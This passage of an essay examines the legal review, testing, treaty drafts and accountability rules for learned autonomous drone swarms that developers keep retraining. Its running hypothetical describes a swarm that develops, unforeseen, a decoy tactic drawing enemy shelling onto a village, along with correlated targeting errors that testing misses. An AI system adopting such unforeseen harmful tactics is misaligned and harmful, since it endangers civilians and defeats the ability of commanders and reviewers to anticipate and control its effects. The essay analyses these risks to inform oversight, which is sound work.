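The commander also needs to know whether the drones are likely to make mistakes together. Suppose each of twelve drones has a 2% chance of mistaking a farm's tractor for a launcher. If they err independently, there is a 22% chance that at least one attacks the farm, but almost no chance that all twelve do. If they share one picture of the area and agree on targets, there may be a 2% chance that all twelve attack it. The average number of drones attacking the farm is 0.24 in both cases, but in the second case an error would probably kill everyone there. Testing one drone at a time would not distinguish the two cases. The law has no formula for weighing either risk against the military value of destroying the launchers, so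 the commander must judge.

The rules on attacks apply less clearly to the earlier decoy example, in which the enemy's shells hit the village and the decoy may not have attacked anyone. Additional Protocol I also requires constant care to spare civilians in military operations generally, which would cover the decoy's flight. The law is less settled on how far a commander must account for harm from enemy fire. Still, a commander who knew that the swarm used decoys would have good reason to keep it away from the village.

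### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, writes, giving his own views, that reviewers normally assess a weapon for its intended circumstances of use. If those circumstances change, further legal advice is needed. Commanders who respect any limits set by the review can then assume that the weapons their state issues are lawful.

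Legal review is harder to apply to a swarm whose developers keep retraining it. The drones, warheads and intended use can all stay the same while the new weights produce a different tactic. If developers retrain the swarm every week and a review takes three weeks, each version will be three versions behind the latest by the time lawyers approve it.

Reviewing only the important changes would reduce the work. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), takes this approach. It calls for states to review changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or its anticipated effects. But developers may not know whether retraining has made such a change until they have tested the new version. An unchanged success rate would be weak evidence that nothing important had changed, because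 a new decoy tactic could leave it the same.

A state could instead review the limits placed on the policy. If separate software keeps the drones inside an approved area, and retraining cannot alter that software, lawyers could approve the area limit for every version. They could not do this for a rule that depends on the network recognising civilians, because retraining may change the network's error rate. If a swarm learns in use, reviewers would have to rely even more on limits that learning cannot alter, because they would never have a final set of weights to assess.

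### What the Pentagon requires

The main American policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every strike. A commander could exercise the required judgement by choosing a swarm's task, area and time limit, if those choices provided enough control in the circumstances.

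Senior officials must review and approve many new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need. A new version of an approved weapon needs another review if changes to, for example, its algorithms or intended targets fundamentally alter its use.

Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions, including against enemies who adapt. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask for further input. After the first operational tests, developers must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features. They must also look for new operating states and new ways for the weapon to move between them.

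That last check suits software with a list of modes, such as search, attack and return. A retrained swarm might keep the same three modes but begin using one drone as a decoy while searching. A check of the modes alone would miss this, so testers would also have to compare how the old and new versions fly. The directive's broader testing requirements could cover that comparison, but someone would still have to decide which behaviour to measure.

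The Pentagon now has fewer independent staff to oversee such tests. Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check weapons independently of the people developing them. The armed services run most operational tests, while the office oversees the tests of major programmes and reports the results to Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

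The order left the directive's requirements in place, and an office with less duplicated work might give developers useful answers sooner. But swarms with learned behaviour need more testing than most weapons, especially if their developers often retrain them. With about half the staff and no contractors, the office will find it harder to notice when a service has tested too little or chosen test conditions that suit the swarm.

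### Is prediction enough without explanation?

A commander could forecast a swarm's effects fairly well without being able to explain its choices. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that such forecasts will often be enough. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. Some missiles, for example, find radar stations by their radio signals, and the soldiers who launch them mainly need to know when they work. Wood thinks the same applies to more complex systems. Explanations help the engineers who design a system or investigate its faults, but are less useful to the people who deploy it.

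Wood compares soldiers who work with AI to those who work with animals. A dog's handler can learn to predict the dog without being able to explain how its brain works. Wood therefore puts more weight on close teamwork between people and machines than on explanations. He also warns that explanations may make people overconfident, or become a mere formality before they use a weapon. The earlier experiments on explaining learned agents support his caution.

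The comparison with animals is less convincing for a swarm whose developers retrain it overnight. A handler gets to know one dog over months, whereas an operator's experience with last week's version of the swarm may not apply to this week's. Experience is also a weak basis for predicting how the swarm will behave in new conditions, such as snow.

Wood writes in his article that the air-combat programs in the AlphaDogfight Trials were almost certainly opaque, but that fights between jets leave much less room for targeting mistakes or ethically suspect behaviour. This is plausible for two jets fighting in an empty sky. Even so, Heron's program surprised many observers with its close head-on attacks, and similar surprises would matter more in a fight over a town.

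Boothby is more doubtful than Wood about relying on test results. A system may give the right answers in tests for the wrong reasons, then apply the same reasoning elsewhere with disastrous results. He asks whether such a system can discriminate between lawful and unlawful targets in the sense the law requires. He also asks whether linked AI systems might be impossible to explain as a whole, even if people could explain each part. Mi and colleagues' account of herding suggests that the whole can sometimes be explained.

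One objection to requiring explanations is that people make mistakes and can't always explain themselves either. Boothby replies that investigators can usually identify and understand a person's mistake and learn from it, but with AI they may not find out what went wrong in time, or ever. This argument is strongest when many drones run the same weights, because every copy can repeat the mistake until investigators find the fault.

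Boothby leaves room for armed forces to use some systems they can't explain. He expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to set a threshold for each use. A decision to use a nuclear weapon might require a score of ten out of ten, and other uses of force would generally need a high score. But a single score could hide information a commander needs. A swarm might be excellent at avoiding collisions but poor at recognising ambulances, so the two abilities should not be averaged.

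He also wants testers to have a complete list of what can make a system perform badly, and to check that it reliably warns its operator when it isn't working as designed. Such a list is probably impossible for a learned swarm, since nobody can identify every situation it might handle badly. Warnings would also miss many learned tactics, because a swarm that uses a decoy may be working exactly as its training shaped it to.

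In *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a study of transparency in military AI, Marijan (2025) asks how much operators must understand before others can fairly hold them accountable. A useful standard would require commanders to know what kinds of target the swarm may attack, the conditions in which testers found failures, and how to stop it. Requiring them to know how every part of the system connects would be unreasonable for a neural network with millions of weights, and that knowledge would tell them little about the swarm's tactics. Engineers and investigators need access to much more, including the weights and logs.

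### Should states ban unpredictable weapons?

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. It described unpredictable weapons as those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will attack, or when and where. Without a good forecast of the effects, a commander can't properly compare civilian harm with military advantage. A ban would settle the worst cases before anyone had to make that comparison under pressure.

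Every weapon is somewhat unpredictable, since even a shell can land in the wrong place, and it is difficult to decide how much unpredictability is too much. Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, examines this problem in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). He notes that the experts in Geneva repeatedly considered requiring autonomous weapons to be "adequately predictable" but could not agree on it. Predictability has a basis in existing law, and engineers can measure parts of it. But the term is open-ended, and criteria for it are hard to set in advance. Armed forces also want their weapons to be unpredictable to the enemy. Liivoja concludes that any future agreement should spell out what predictability requires.

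A ban on unpredictable effects would avoid some of these problems. It would allow a swarm's individual moves to surprise the enemy, as long as the commander could predict the effects that matter for civilians. States would still have to agree on how much evidence is enough and which conditions the tests must cover.

Some governments oppose new restrictions. According to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing case for additional prohibitions. It also said that these weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. Türkiye also opposes a binding agreement. In another United Nations transcript, its delegate said that the references to control and human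 judgement in the experts' text set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control.

There is a good case for relying on existing law. Its rules already prohibit attacking civilians and using weapons whose effects attackers can't limit as the law requires, whatever the technology. A treaty written for today's neural networks might soon be out of date, and a very broad one could prohibit a swarm that harms fewer civilians than the artillery it would replace.

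However, the general rules don't specify how many tests a learned swarm needs, or when retraining makes it a new weapon. States can give very different answers and keep their reviews secret, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a state is following the law. Austria warned at the same preparatory meeting that many national approaches could undermine the law. Russia's claim about reduced harm is a forecast, and would need evidence for each swarm and setting. A treaty could oblige states to produce that evidence before using a swarm, though it wouldn't make the swarm's behaviour easier to forecast.

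### What the Geneva experts drafted

The experts met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Their draft of 18 December 2025 was provisional, since nothing was final until they had agreed on everything. One of its two provisions on prediction prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances. Under the other, the people responsible should be able to adequately anticipate and control the effects, partly by limiting the types of target and the duration, area and number of attacks.

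Neither provision requires anyone to predict a swarm's routes or tactics. This seems sensible for the orchard attack, where it doesn't matter which drone hits which launcher. But the prohibition covers effects "in attack", so it might not apply to a decoy that draws fire onto a village without attacking anything. The other provision is broader, but the draft says only that states "should" follow it.

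Under the draft, a weapon should not be able to significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. In September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the experts to keep a similar assurance that only a human could change the targets and mission parameters. This would stop a swarm from extending its own area or adding a new type of target, but not necessarily from learning a new tactic within the same area and against the same targets. A policy frozen before launch would also comply, even if nobody had discovered its tactics by then.

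The December draft is less demanding about explanation. Under it, states should ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects, through realistic simulations and operator training. They should also provide understandable displays and controls, and take measures against automation bias. The draft doesn't require an explanation of why a weapon took a particular action, so a swarm could meet these conditions even if its developers couldn't explain why one drone flew at a gun.

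The chair revised the text again shortly before the experts adopted it. He explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the new version required only that the matter "can be understood" (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). This is easier to comply with, because a state could show that the information was available without showing that an operator had understood it. He also used "material" throughout, because he found words such as "substantially" too ambiguous. States could still disagree about whether a new decoy tactic would count as a material change.

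He removed one paragraph after failing to find wording that enough states accepted. Austria regretted the removal and said the paragraph had covered manufacturing, among other issues. The December draft had told states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully, with narrow exceptions for training and countermeasures.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

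### The November decision

At the Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, the convention's member states gave a group of experts two years to develop an international instrument on autonomous weapons. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, so the decision creates no new obligations for commanders who use swarms.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons*. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, and the conference settled on "develop", Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, considered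 it a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews.

The convention decides by consensus, which gives states that oppose binding rules a strong influence over the outcome. Consensus also makes the main military powers more likely to accept the result. An agreement without them could set stricter standards for predictability, but it would probably apply to fewer of the swarms that armies use.

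### Who is responsible for an unforeseen tactic?

The December draft says that people and states remain responsible for their decisions about autonomous weapons, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. This rules out blaming the swarm but doesn't establish which person, if any, did something wrong.

If the decoy's flight led to the shelling of the village and nobody had known about the tactic, a criminal case against the commander would be difficult. Prosecutors would first have to show that the flight was part of an attack. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the war crime of causing excessive civilian harm also requires that the attacker launched the attack knowing it would cause such harm. A commander who expected an ordinary search would not have known that.

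Commanders can also be criminally responsible for crimes by their forces if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act. But that rule was made for human subordinates. A drone can't commit a war crime, so prosecutors would have to find a person who did, or persuade a court to extend the rule.

Carelessness is easier to prove than criminal knowledge. American military law, for instance, punishes negligent dereliction of duty. An inquiry could ask whether the commander sent the swarm outside its approved conditions, or ignored a warning that it behaved strangely near guns. It could ask the developers whether they watched the replays and included villages in the simulator, and ask the reviewers why they approved a retrained version without new tests. If they all acted reasonably on the information they had, there may be nobody to punish.

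The state can be responsible even then. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of its armed forces, and liable for compensation if it breaks the rules. Victims wouldn't need to prove that a particular officer had a guilty mind, but they would still need to show a violation, and the state could reply that nobody could have expected the harm.

That defence is weaker for a learned swarm than it first appears. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected. Such a person could know that training sometimes produces unforeseen tactics without knowing which ones. Armed forces that have no good basis for forecasting a swarm's effects near a village know this before launch, and using the swarm there anyway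 could itself break the rules on precautions or indiscriminate attacks.

The defence weakens further after the first accident. Once an inquiry has linked the shelling to a decoy tactic, the armed force can't credibly call the next such shelling unforeseeable. A state that fears liability therefore has a reason to avoid investigating too closely or searching for harmful tactics before deployment. A rule based on what people should have known reduces that incentive, because it also covers those who chose not to look. The December draft would require states to have effective procedures for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations. But Marijan expects military AI to remain highly classified and outside evaluation to be difficult. The people who decide what a commander should have known may therefore often belong to the commander's own armed force.
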